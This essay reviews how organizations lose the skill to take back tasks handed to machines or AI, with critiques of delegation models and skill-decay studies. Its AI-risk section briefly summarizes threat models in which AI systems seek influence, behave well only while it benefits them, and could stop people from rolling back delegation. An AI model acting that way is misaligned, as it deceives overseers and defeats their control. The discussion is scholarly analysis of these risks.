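# Loss of institutional skill as a barrier to taking back automated functions

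## What an organization loses when it stops doing a task

An organization that gives a task to a machine usually stops doing the task itself, and may eventually lose the ability to do it. This loss may go unnoticed while the machine works. It becomes a barrier when new management or a regulator wants the task back, or when a government wants to reclaim a decision it meant to hand to an AI system only during an emergency (crisis delegation).

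*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that replaced its software for fixed-asset accounting, the bookkeeping for buildings, machines and the like, with a less automated product. The firm was free to make the change, but its accountants had lost the skill to do the work.

Taking back an automated function means having people perform the task again. An organization that has stopped doing a task may have lost its institutional skill, meaning its ability to perform the task with its own staff, procedures, equipment and training. This skill includes more than the competence of individual employees. A firm can employ excellent accountants and still be unable to produce a set of accounts by hand, because the checking procedure has lapsed or nobody remembers who passed what to whom.

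### Five ways the ability goes

Researchers classify the causes of organizational knowledge loss in different ways. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, lists seven, including poor storage of lessons, staff turnover and restructuring. Mariano, Casey and Olivera (2020), in *Organizational forgetting Part I*, sort them into individuals, processes, tools and organizational context. For a task that a machine has taken over, it is more useful to sort the causes by what would reverse the loss, which gives five groups.

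Skill decay is the decline in one person's performance after a period without practice. Skill erosion is the gradual loss of skill in people who keep their jobs while a machine does the task. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) give the example of a lathe operator who is out of practice at making parts for a product the firm dropped three years earlier. This kind of loss begins as soon as practice stops, and it is gradual. It is also the cheapest to remedy, because people retain some of the skill and can rebuild it by practicing again with someone at hand to correct mistakes.

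An organization can also lose skill suddenly when skilled people leave. If only one employee knows what to do when a particular machine starts to vibrate, that knowledge is lost when the employee retires. Broekema points to mass retirements and reorganizations, which can remove a whole group's experience within a short time. Practice can't restore the skill once the people who had it are gone. The organization has to call the person back, hire a substitute, or have arranged a handover beforehand. Nelson and Winter caution that a handover's success depends on how much of the knowledge can be put into words, whether the training period resembles the full job, and whether the departing employee really wants to pass the knowledge on.

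When an organization closes a training pipeline, the sequence of junior work and instruction that produces new experts, the effects take much longer to show. The organization can look fully capable for years because its existing experts still work there. The US Navy closed such a pipeline when it stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars. Automation can close one without anyone deciding to, because, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note, intelligent systems take over the detailed work through which people acquire expertise. Reopening a pipeline takes at least one full course of training and requires someone who can still teach.

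An organization can also lose the equipment, records and supplies that a task requires. A hospital that wants to return to paper charts may find that nobody prints the forms any more. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) mentions lost records and technologies that no longer work. Suppliers may also close or drop a product line. Clearing a storeroom can cause the whole loss in an afternoon. Replacing what was lost mostly takes money, and the delay depends on the manufacturer's delivery time.

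In the last case, the work has outgrown the staff, even though no skill has been lost. Suppose a bank's clerks once cleared a few thousand payments a day by hand and its computers now clear millions. Even if all the clerks came back with their old skills, they could not keep up. The gap widens as the business grows, and retraining does nothing to close it, so the bank would need many more clerks or far fewer payments.

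Most losses combine several of these. If the organization can make the repairs at the same time, the slowest one determines when it can resume the task. Often it has to make them in sequence, so the delays add up. For example, an organization that has scrapped its equipment and dismissed its instructors has to replace the equipment before anyone can train on it.

### Why a manual preserves only part of a skill

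Writing everything down while the experts are still around preserves only part of what they know, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often cannot fully write down. Michael Polanyi, the scientist and philosopher who made this idea central to his account of knowledge, wrote, "We know more than we can tell". One of his examples is the swimmer, who stays afloat by keeping more air than usual in the lungs but generally does not realize it, so a swimming teacher who is unaware of this cannot put it in a handbook.

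Nelson and Winter add the example of landing an aeroplane. The instructions fit into a short paragraph, which a reader could memorize in minutes and still be unable to land. But they concede that in a few emergencies people on the ground have talked an untrained person down by radio, so instructions can help a good deal when the stakes are high enough. Tacitness is a matter of degree. Elementary algebra is easier to put into words than carpentry, and carpentry is easier than gymnastics. How much of a skill a manual preserves therefore depends on the task, and a tax calculation should presumably survive on paper better than a surgical technique.

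Manuals help rusty experts least. Nelson and Winter argue that what these experts remember is nearly always a better starting point for relearning than more text. Beginners gain more from a manual, but most of their learning still comes from supervised practice. It is therefore important to know which former practitioners the organization still employs, because ten of them without a manual are probably in a better position than ten novices with an excellent one.

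An organization's skill involves more than the skills of its individual members. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use "routines" to mean the rules, procedures, conventions and technologies through which an organization operates. Nelson and Winter regard routines as the main form of an organization's memory and hold that organizations remember largely by doing. "Memory" here is a metaphor for knowledge held in employees' heads, in files and in the arrangement of the equipment. Much of it lies in how one person's knowledge fits with the next person's. For example, a signal for "down a little more" is useless unless the crane operator can read it. No single member understands the whole process, and each knows things that can't be put into words, so no written account can be complete, and blueprints cover only a small part of the process.

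Levitt and March observe that routines can survive considerable staff turnover. This holds while a routine is in use, because newcomers learn the work from the people beside them. A department can replace all its members over twenty years and still do its job. Once it stops doing the work, newcomers can no longer learn it this way, and the skills of those who leave are not replaced. Levitt and March also say that organizations find old, unused skills hard to retrieve.

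Nelson and Winter's comparison of two ways to copy a factory helps explain the difficulty. A firm that builds a second plant can use the first as a template. It can send people to watch, transfer some experienced workers, and check the original when something goes wrong. A firm that copies an uncooperative rival's plant has no such access and must work out many of the details itself. An organization whose last human team has dispersed is in much the same position as the second firm, even though it is trying to copy work it once did.

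An organization that has lost the skill to do a task can still take it back if it finds people or institutions elsewhere that still practise the task and can teach or perform it. It may not need many of them. Nelson and Winter expect the first handful of experienced staff to save most of the learning cost, with diminishing returns after that. Equipment can be of very little use without such people. In Hungary, Polanyi watched a new imported machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. This is a single anecdote, and it concerns moving a process to a new site rather than reviving an old one.

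### Losing a skill by accident and on purpose

Organizational forgetting is the loss of an organization's accumulated production experience over time, whatever the cause. Some writers use the term more narrowly, including Broekema, who reserves it for unintentional loss and calls the deliberate disposal of knowledge "unlearning". Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), who examined the subject through case studies in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, take the wider view. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, an article for managers they wrote with Thomas Lawrence in MIT Sloan Management Review, classifies forgetting by whether it is accidental or purposeful and whether the knowledge is new or entrenched. A company may lose new knowledge before it is established, or deliberately reject it, as with bad habits picked up from a partner. Entrenched knowledge may decay unnoticed, or managers may discard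 it because it ties the company to its past.

Automation combines deliberate and accidental loss of entrenched knowledge. Managers choose to stop doing a task, and the company later loses the ability to do it, which they seldom intended. The company may then have to reinvent that knowledge or buy it back.

Letting the skill go can be reasonable. Keeping an unused skill costs money, and Nelson and Winter point out that it brings no economic return if the present routine will continue indefinitely. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some erosion comes with the technology's benefits; few people need to regret losing the skill of changing gears by hand. If letting the skill go proves to be a mistake, the error was in forecasting that nobody would want the task back. An organization that doubts the forecast can schedule drills or keep a standby unit. Nelson and Winter consider both expensive,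 and they warn that a drill is worse practice than the real work because everyone knows it is a drill.

Outsiders can usually trace a deliberate closure more easily than an accidental loss, because a closure tends to leave evidence such as a date or a cancelled course. An accidental loss may show no sign until the organization tries to resume the task and fails. In the accounting firm's case, the researchers concluded that workers and managers may both be unaware of skill erosion while it is happening.

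### When skill is not the obstacle

A function can stay automated for reasons unrelated to skill. A statute may assign the decision to the automated system, or a contract may bar the customer from running the process itself. Management may not want to give up the savings. Vested interests, including those of the department that runs the machine, may also stand in the way. Nelson and Winter describe a settled routine as a truce among people with competing interests, who guard its terms so closely that changes which look easy from outside never happen.

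To separate these obstacles from loss of skill, suppose that the organization had full legal authority, a willing management and no internal opponents, and ordered its staff to start doing the task immediately. Whatever still went wrong would be due to missing institutional skill.

Of the reasons for leaving a task automated, the hardest to separate from lost skill is that the machine is better at it. If it is, leaving the task with the machine may be a sound choice, and there is no barrier. But Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which good results with an inferior procedure lead an organization to keep using it, so the organization never gains enough experience with a superior procedure to make it worth using. By the same logic, comparing a machine in daily use with people who have not done the task for five years partly measures the effect of those years without practice.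 Anyone who says that the machine outperforms the staff should specify whether they mean today's staff or those who handed the task over. Levitt and March add that the trap is unlikely to hold where the difference in potential is large, so a machine with a big enough advantage would outperform both groups.

### Doing the task and judging the machine

Performing a task and judging how well a machine performs it are separate abilities. An editor can spot a bad paragraph without being able to write a good one, and a fast typist may be a poor proofreader. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues separate the two in their model of skill erosion, where "competence maintenance" and "output assessment" are distinct parts of a worker's attention to the job. They worry most about employees who remain accountable for work they no longer understand well enough to respond when the automation fails.

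An organization needs the skill to judge the work so it can recognize when to take a function back, and the skill to do the work once it has decided to. A company that keeps reviewers but no practitioners may correctly detect that its system is failing but have no one who can take over. Conversely, staff who could still do the work may not find out that they are needed because they have stopped checking the system, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

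Regularly reviewing a machine's output may preserve some of the skill needed to do the task. But if skills last through exercise, as Nelson and Winter hold, review mainly preserves the skill of reviewing. An experiment in which professionals look for errors in an AI system's work is therefore weak evidence of how well they would manage without the system, and vice versa.

### Four measurements

Cases of lost skill come from factories, cockpits, hospitals and offices, and they are hard to compare without a common set of facts. Four are enough for most purposes:

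- Time unused: how long people had not been doing the task. The starting point is often blurred, because machines tend to take over piece by piece and a few people may go on doing the odd case by hand.
- What was lost: which of the five losses had occurred. "They forgot how" can conceal a missing tool or a workload that had grown tenfold.
- Time to resume: the interval between the decision to resume and competent performance. A first usable result and a return to the old speed and quality may lie far apart, and a figure for one is no estimate of the other.
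- Source of the skill: former staff, written records, an outside source, or reinvention from scratch. A quick recovery with the help of a neighbour who still did the work by hand offers little comfort to an organization whose neighbours have all automated the same task.

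## The argument that delegation becomes hard to reverse, and the models behind it

Worries about handing important work to machines often come down to an argument about time. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An organization delegates a function to a machine.
2. Its people stop practising the function.
3. Their ability to perform it decays.
4. The ability decays faster than the decision to take the function back arrives.
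5. Rebuilding the ability takes longer than the situation allows.
6. Therefore, formal authority to revoke the delegation is not enough to take the function back.

Almost everyone accepts that unused skills fade, but people disagree about how quickly they fade and how long they take to recover. If staff lose a tenth of their ability in a year and management decides after a month to take the function back, there is almost nothing to rebuild. If staff need a fortnight to get back into practice and the organization can wait three months, the loss is an inconvenience rather than a barrier. Because these times differ between tasks, someone can reasonably accept the argument for landing an airliner and reject it for processing expense claims.

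How hard it is to reverse a crisis delegation depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a government lets an AI system decide which districts lose electricity during a winter fuel shortage, and intends to return the decisions to its control-room staff in spring. After three months, the staff would probably remember most of the job. But if ministers keep extending the arrangement for six years because it works and ending it looks risky, half the staff may have left, their replacements will never have ordered a power cut, and the network will have grown. Ministers are most likely to revoke the delegation when something has gone wrong, perhaps in the middle of another shortage. They can revoke it quickly, but the staff would then have to do the job at its hardest, with the least time to relearn it. Most of the skill loss in this example comes from the repeated extensions rather than the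 original emergency.

### From the control room to AI risk

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made most of this argument about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who only watch an automated process may become beginners again, because their precise timing fades without use. When they have to take over, something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

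Even operators who have lost no skill cannot take over instantly. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in suddenly by an alarm starts without that knowledge. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had also once run them by hand, but their successors would never have done so. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

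Bainbridge treated skill loss as a known fact and did not estimate how quickly it happens. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that rely heavily on technology and found the same problems, even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

Writers on AI risk have extended the argument to whole societies, but lost skill plays a smaller part in their versions than one might expect. In *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, people come to depend on automated systems until society could not recover if many of them failed together. Christiano expected such a collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In a less dramatic version, military leaders who are still formally in command issue an order and nothing happens. This is close to the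 conclusion above, but the main reason is that some of the AI systems have come to seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano named two obstacles to rolling back such a delegation: people would have no other options, and the system could stop them. Lost skill helps explain only the first.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give skill a larger role in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They describe "enfeeblement", in which people hand over one function after another for convenience, have less and less reason to learn, and end up without the know-how to run their own civilization. Critch and Krueger had used the term in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They worried that institutions with impaired judgment would mismanage dangerous technologies, and wanted societies to track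 abilities such as numeracy and attention span to detect any decline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that each step can be rational for the person who takes it while making it a little harder to act without AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tell a fictional story about delegation in a crisis. Military leaders who fear a surprise attack reluctantly give AI systems more and more control over retaliation, after years of insisting on a "human in the loop". One system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began. The story supports a worry about speed, which better-preserved skills would not remove, because even newly trained officers would have had no time to intervene.

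Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces those contributions, people lose influence even if no AI system ever rebels. Loss of skill is secondary to this argument, since even perfectly trained officials would lose their leverage once nobody needed them. However, one mechanism in the paper, "anticipatory disinvestment", bears directly on retraining. Firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the task, so training could start to decline before any machine does the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. If progress stalled, some of the expected automation would never arrive,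 and organizations would regret having stopped training people for the work.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, examines what may remain after an organization withdraws an AI system. This includes "capability debris", meaning a shortage of skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge and weakened confidence in human judgment. Frimpong proposes a good test for it: "Could staff perform the pre-AI task competently today, without the system?" However, the evidence that organizations fail this test is thin. Frimpong discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The case shows lasting harm to families and to trust in government, but not a loss of skill. Frimpong also concedes that any lasting effect of Amazon's abandoned hiring tool on the company's recruiters is an inference.

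Frimpong's remedy is a decommissioning checklist that includes interviewing operators and looking for gaps in their training. An organization would do better to make these checks while the system is still running, because it will need the skill as soon as the system is withdrawn.

### Objections to each premise

Many of the skills that organizations hand over are obsolete, and losing them does almost no harm. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts this for grinding grain, using logarithm tables and navigating by the stars. But a task can become obsolete while the understanding people gained by doing it remains useful. A physician who no longer does every calculation by hand still has to notice when a number makes no clinical sense. Yao also argues that refusing an automated system means little if people can do nothing after refusing. Organizations can misjudge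 which skills are obsolete. The US Navy, for example, later wanted star navigation back. Still, many functions fall outside the argument, because it applies only to those that somebody may have good reason to reclaim.

People also don't have to stop practising, since an employer that needs a human fallback has a reason to maintain one. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI system outperforms its workers when it functions but sometimes fails. Giving workers more of the task lowers current output but builds skill they can use when the AI fails. In the model, the firm does give workers some of this practice. But greater reliability makes the fallback less valuable, and workers also learn less from a system that never fails, so practice can be greatest at a moderate level of reliability. This is at odds with Bainbridge's point that the most reliable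 systems call for the most training.

Workers who change jobs take their skill with them. Singh and colleagues find that this mobility leads firms to invest less in giving workers practice if workers care little about what a job teaches them. If workers care a lot, firms may compete for them by offering more practice, chiefly to the more skilled. So some practice will survive without regulation, though not necessarily among the people or in the functions where it would be needed to reverse delegation later.

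AI could perhaps keep the loss of skill from mattering by recording how experts work before they leave, then coaching their successors at any hour and setting them exercises. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice would achieve much, because people neither understand nor remember knowledge they have never used. An AI tutor connected to a simulator can offer practice and feedback, so relying on one is more defensible than relying on manuals. How much this helps depends on the task. According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one, and no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. An organization that takes a task back because it distrusts its AI, or because the AI is down, also needs a tutor that does not share the same fault or outage.

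The decision to take a function back might also come early enough. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible of the harms it considers and, in principle, the simplest to repair, by reinstating the practice that AI displaced. Managers can see the decline in assessments that used to show competence, but only if somebody still assesses people without the AI. Otherwise the erosion can go unnoticed, as at the accounting firm, because, as Yao explains, the early signs look like improvement, such as cleaner reports and faster decisions. An organization that only inspects output will probably find out too late, but one that makes its staff do the work unaided once or twice a year has a fair chance of keeping the fourth premise false.

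An organization that has lost a skill could hire people who still have it or retrain those who once did. For a single organization, this is a strong objection to the claim that delegation is hard to reverse. If its competitors still do the work by hand, it can recruit from them within months. Singh and colleagues show that two identical firms can end up in this arrangement, with one investing in skill and the other drawing on the shared labour pool. But some firms have to keep training people. If every firm in an industry automates over the same few years, they end up competing for the same ageing experts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems for assigning work between people and AI should also aim to develop people's skills. This would slow current work somewhat in order to train future experts.

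The organization may not need to take back the whole function at once. A hospital can treat emergencies and postpone the rest, and a bank can pay wages and pensions before it settles anything else. Partial service requires fewer people and gives the organization time to train more. But the remaining cases take as much skill as before and may well be the difficult ones, and someone has to be competent to choose them. Some functions can't be divided at all. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, but pointed out that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilized instead.

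The step from the premises to the conclusion is also open to objection, because the owner of an AI system that performs badly can replace it with a better one without needing the people who used to do the work. Firms usually deal with bad software this way, and I think this is the best reply to the whole argument for most commercial failures.

Switching to another automated system does not help if it has the same fault, as in the correlated failures that Christiano feared, or if the delegation was revoked because people ought to make the decision. Somebody also has to judge whether the new system is better, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that this ability may fade too.

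### The enrichment paradox

None of these writers puts numbers on the speed of decay or the time to rebuild. Two models from 2026 attempt it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population that shares its work with AI, using one equation for human capability and another for delegation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
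|---|---|---|
| H | human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence) | starts near 0.8 |
| D | share of tasks delegated to AI, from 0 to 1 | starts near 0.1 |
| t | time, in units with no fixed length | 200 steps |
| α | learning rate | 0.05 |
| ε | capacity to relearn from nothing, through education or training | 0.01 |
| β | forgetting rate | 0.03 |
| K | capability of the AI, on the same scale as H | varies from 0.50 to 0.99 |
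| γ | how strongly people respond to the gap between K and H | 0.5 |
| δ | strength of social pressure to delegate | 0.5 |
| D̄ | average delegation in the population, equal to D if everyone is alike | none |

In the capability equation, people learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn slowly when they know little, because H + ε is small, and when they are near mastery, because 1 − H is small. The last term represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. In the delegation equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. Social pressure can only increase delegation.

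For any K below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. Either people keep full capability and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no capability. The starting point determines which outcome a population reaches.

The threshold near 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 individuals with some random variation. When K was below 0.80, average capability ended above 0.80. It ended at 0.594 for K = 0.85, 0.162 for K = 0.90 and 0.045 for K = 0.95. Park and colleagues place the threshold where capability falls most steeply, and call the result a paradox because a better AI leaves people less skilled.

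The exact threshold of 0.85 deserves little weight. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is ahead of them from the start. When the paper's simulation instead starts at 0.95 with almost no delegation, capability stays near 1 for every K below 1, and the threshold disappears. The threshold also shifts with "scope", the share of tasks that AI can do, which appears in neither equation. To place real systems on the scale, the paper divides AI scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by human scores. This puts GPT-4 at 0.86, but a high exam score is weak evidence that a system can do 86% of anyone's job. The result at K = 1 depends less on such choices. Once the AI matches the most capable people, full delegation is the only stable outcome unless something outside the equations limits it.

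### Is the loss nearly irreversible?

Park and colleagues claim that a population which has lost a capability could hardly recover it even if the AI disappeared. They put the time to climb from zero to one half at about 2,000 units, and write that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With delegation held at zero, it reduces to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

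and integrating from H = 0 to H = ½ gives

t = ln[(½ + ε) / (½ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

For ε = 0.01 this is ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α, which is roughly 92 units at the baseline learning rate of 0.05. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), or 100/α, which assumes learning stays at its slow initial rate. But learning speeds up as people learn, because the growth term includes H. A sensitivity analysis in the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which matches the equation if capability starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

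Capability recovers faster than it is lost. Under full delegation with β = 0.03, it takes about 146 units of time to fall from 0.8 to 0.01, and with full practice it climbs back in about 105. If a unit is a month, ten years of full delegation would take capability from 0.8 to about 0.02, and eight years of practice would restore it. Eight years is far too long in an emergency, so a corrected version of the model could still support the fifth premise, but not claims that recovery would take centuries. Cutting ε tenfold, to 0.001, lengthens the climb to one half only from 4.6/α to 6.9/α. Recovery becomes impossible only if ε is exactly zero, which means there is nobody and nothing left to learn from.

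The delegation equation creates the trap. Suppose managers cut delegation to 1% of tasks instead of zero, while capability is near zero and K is 0.9. People still see that the AI is far better than they are, and in about ten time units they are delegating half their work again, with their capability barely changed. To escape, managers would have to enforce the ban until their staff had roughly caught up with the AI, which takes about 135 units at the baseline rate. For most of that time, the staff would be doing visibly worse work than the AI. The model therefore gives more reason to doubt that an organization could keep the ban in place than to doubt that its people could relearn.

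The same holds for the proposed remedy of compulsory practice. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. This is 92% more capability, as the paper says, but still less than a third of full competence. Raising capability above one half requires people to do 40% of tasks without AI.

Real organizations may recover more slowly than these equations predict, because the equations don't account for instructors who may have retired, equipment that must be reordered or a backlog of work.

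### What the calibration can support

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate for four groups: students who had used a chatbot for four sessions, doctors after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy, drivers who had used satellite navigation for three years, and airline pilots after some 20 years with autopilots. For each group, they calculated β = −ln(1 − loss)/t from one loss and one duration, t. The rates run from 0.047 per session for the students to 0.002 per month for the pilots. A formula with one unknown fits any single loss exactly, so the fit is no evidence for the shape of the curve. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the fit has no degrees of freedom.

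The four loss figures also measure different things. For the pilots, the authors read a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% fall in average capability. But if every pilot slipped from 71 points to 69 on a test with a pass mark of 70, all of them would fail after losing less than 3% of their score. A failure rate can also understate the decline, if people get much worse but still pass. The students' figure compares them with classmates who worked without AI, so part of the gap may be skill they never learned rather than skill they lost. For the drivers, the authors turned a correlation of −0.68 between use of navigation devices and spatial memory into a decline of about 30%, but a correlation shows how closely two things vary together, not how far either has fallen.

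None of the four calibrations measures relearning, and recovery time depends mainly on the learning rate, α. The paper gives three values for α: 1.0 in the calibration, 0.05 in the simulations and 0.013 in a fit to school test scores. By the formula above, recovery from zero to one half takes about 5, 92 or 350 time units, respectively. A unit may be a session, a week, a month or a year.

The authors' main test uses the school scores, which come from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 mathematics results from 15 countries. But the authors used each country's internet adoption as its rate of delegation, so they tested only the capability equation, not the feedback that produces the threshold and the trap. They accept that the data cannot establish cause, and they call the threshold a hypothesis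 until a study follows people over time.

### A model without recovery

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models the ability of public institutions to contest the recommendations of AI systems. The story is relevant to crisis delegation. Governments that lurch from one emergency to the next move their analysts to urgent work, lose the people who could think about long-term risks, and delegate more as a result. In the equation, each year's capacity equals the previous year's multiplied by

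1 − 0.08 × (share of decisions delegated) − 0.09 (if the capacity goes unused)

In Sahoo's equation, capacity can only fall or stay level, so an institution that took back every decision and practised daily would still not regain any. Sahoo argues separately that rebuilding capacity would cost too much to compete with further spending on AI. That may be true, but the equation cannot support this claim because it assumes that capacity never recovers. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years in the baseline case, and at 8 to 50 years under other decay rates.

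Those rates are poorly supported. Sahoo backs them with figures from a range of publications, and several of the titles alone raise doubts. Sahoo cites an article called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" for the claim that complex cognitive skills degrade by 10 to 20% a month, and a study of a serial reaction time task for a 5 to 15% monthly loss of professional expertise. The source for capability lost when staff change roles is a paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism. An annual loss of 8% after the privatization of British prisons comes from a book published in 1989, although Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. Sahoo also attributes a yearly loss of 5 to 10% to Levitt and March, whose article is a literature review.

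Sahoo's conversion from monthly to yearly rates would be wrong even if every figure were sound. It scales a loss of 5 to 15% a month to 8 to 12% a year. But losses compound, so someone who loses 5% a month keeps 0.95¹², or 54%, after a year, which is a loss of 46%. At 15% a month, the yearly loss is 86%. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Sahoo comes closer by equating 10 to 20% a month with 60 to 95% a year, but still calls the chosen rate of 9% conservative. If the monthly figures were right, half the capacity would be gone within 4 to 14 months, and a forecast of 15 to 20 years would be far too long.

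Sahoo's historical check, which uses US federal spending, has similar problems. It shows spending on prevention falling from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, which Sahoo describes as a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The federal budget in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was nearer 6%. Even accurate spending figures would not measure what government staff were able to do.

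## Experiments on how long individual skills last, from the laboratory to the cockpit

Park and colleagues had little evidence for the rate of forgetting in their model, and even less for the rate of relearning. Psychologists have been measuring both in individuals for more than a century. In a typical experiment, people practise a task until they reach a set standard, stop for days or months, and are then tested again. The fall in their scores measures skill decay, and the amount of practice they need to regain the standard shows how quickly they relearn.

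One experiment may count typing errors while another times a surgical knot, so researchers who combine experiments in a meta-analysis need a common scale. A usual choice is an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. At d = −1, someone who was average at the end of training has dropped to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group. Someone who started at the 90th percentile has dropped to about the 61st.

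### How much people forget

The best-known meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), combined 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but included only skills that involve physical movement. The table shows the average effect size for each length of disuse.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy in movement skills |
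|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days (Tatel: up to 7) | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | −1.12 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | −2.51 |

The losses after six months are large in both columns, but losses don't grow steadily with time. In Arthur and colleagues' figures, the loss is larger after a week than after two months. This is possible only because each row combines different experiments on different tasks. Some of the tasks were artificial, such as memorizing nonsense syllables, and Tatel suspects that people forget these unusually fast.

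The evidence on long gaps is thin. Half of Arthur and colleagues' results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. Tatel's −2.51 is based on seven results, and the oddly small −0.18 is based on two.

Research has grown considerably since 1998, especially in medicine. Tatel and Phillip Ackerman reviewed the newer work in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. On tests that scored accuracy and speed together, they had lost half after about 11 months.

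These figures can be used to check the forgetting rate, β, in Park and colleagues' model, where an unpractised skill halves in ln(2)/β units of time. Half-lives of 6.5 and 13 months correspond to a β of about 0.11 and 0.05 a month, and the model's baseline is 0.03. If one unit of time in the model is a month, the people in these experiments forgot two to four times as fast as the model's baseline rate. But most participants had learned the task recently, often only for the experiment, so an experienced employee may well forget more slowly.

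Individual losses also vary widely around these averages. In Tatel's dissertation, the length of the gap accounted for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy losses and 5% in speed losses. An employer who knows only that someone has been out of practice for a year therefore knows fairly little about how much that person has forgotten.

Average scores may understate how much skill people have lost, because people start relearning during the test. If a golfer misses the first putt badly and then holes the next nine, the average score for ten putts hides the miss. A poor start matters more in resuscitation, where the first few chest compressions may decide whether the patient survives. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) demonstrated the problem with 150 people who returned to four tasks, including two air traffic control simulations, after a month. Different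 ways of measuring and analysing their performance gave biased estimates of how much skill they had lost.

More than a quarter of the effect sizes in Tatel's dissertation showed people improving after the gap. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, but 122 came from longer ones. Some people may also have worked more slowly to avoid mistakes, so a test that scored only accuracy may have missed part of the decline.

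### Which skills fade fastest

Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mainly cognitive tasks and 0.75 on mainly physical ones. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of mostly military and aviation research, similarly reports that the ability to control a vehicle lasts longer than memory for procedures. In a 1972 experiment with a simulated spacecraft, Sitterley and Berge found that people's control of the craft declined only moderately during the first three months without practice. Their performance of procedures had declined strongly after one month and was much worse after four.

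A possible reason is that people repeat the same few steering movements hundreds of times in one session but may perform each step of a procedure only once. They therefore get more practice at steering during training. They also get more chances to correct themselves during the test, so part of the difference may come from relearning.

It is less clear whether tasks with many steps fade faster. A 2013 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found smaller losses on tasks with many distinct steps (0.26 standard deviations) than on those with few (0.50). Tatel also found that people generally retained complex tasks better. In Johnson (1978), one of the studies in Gawron's review, people learned a conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings and showed no significant loss after 70 days.

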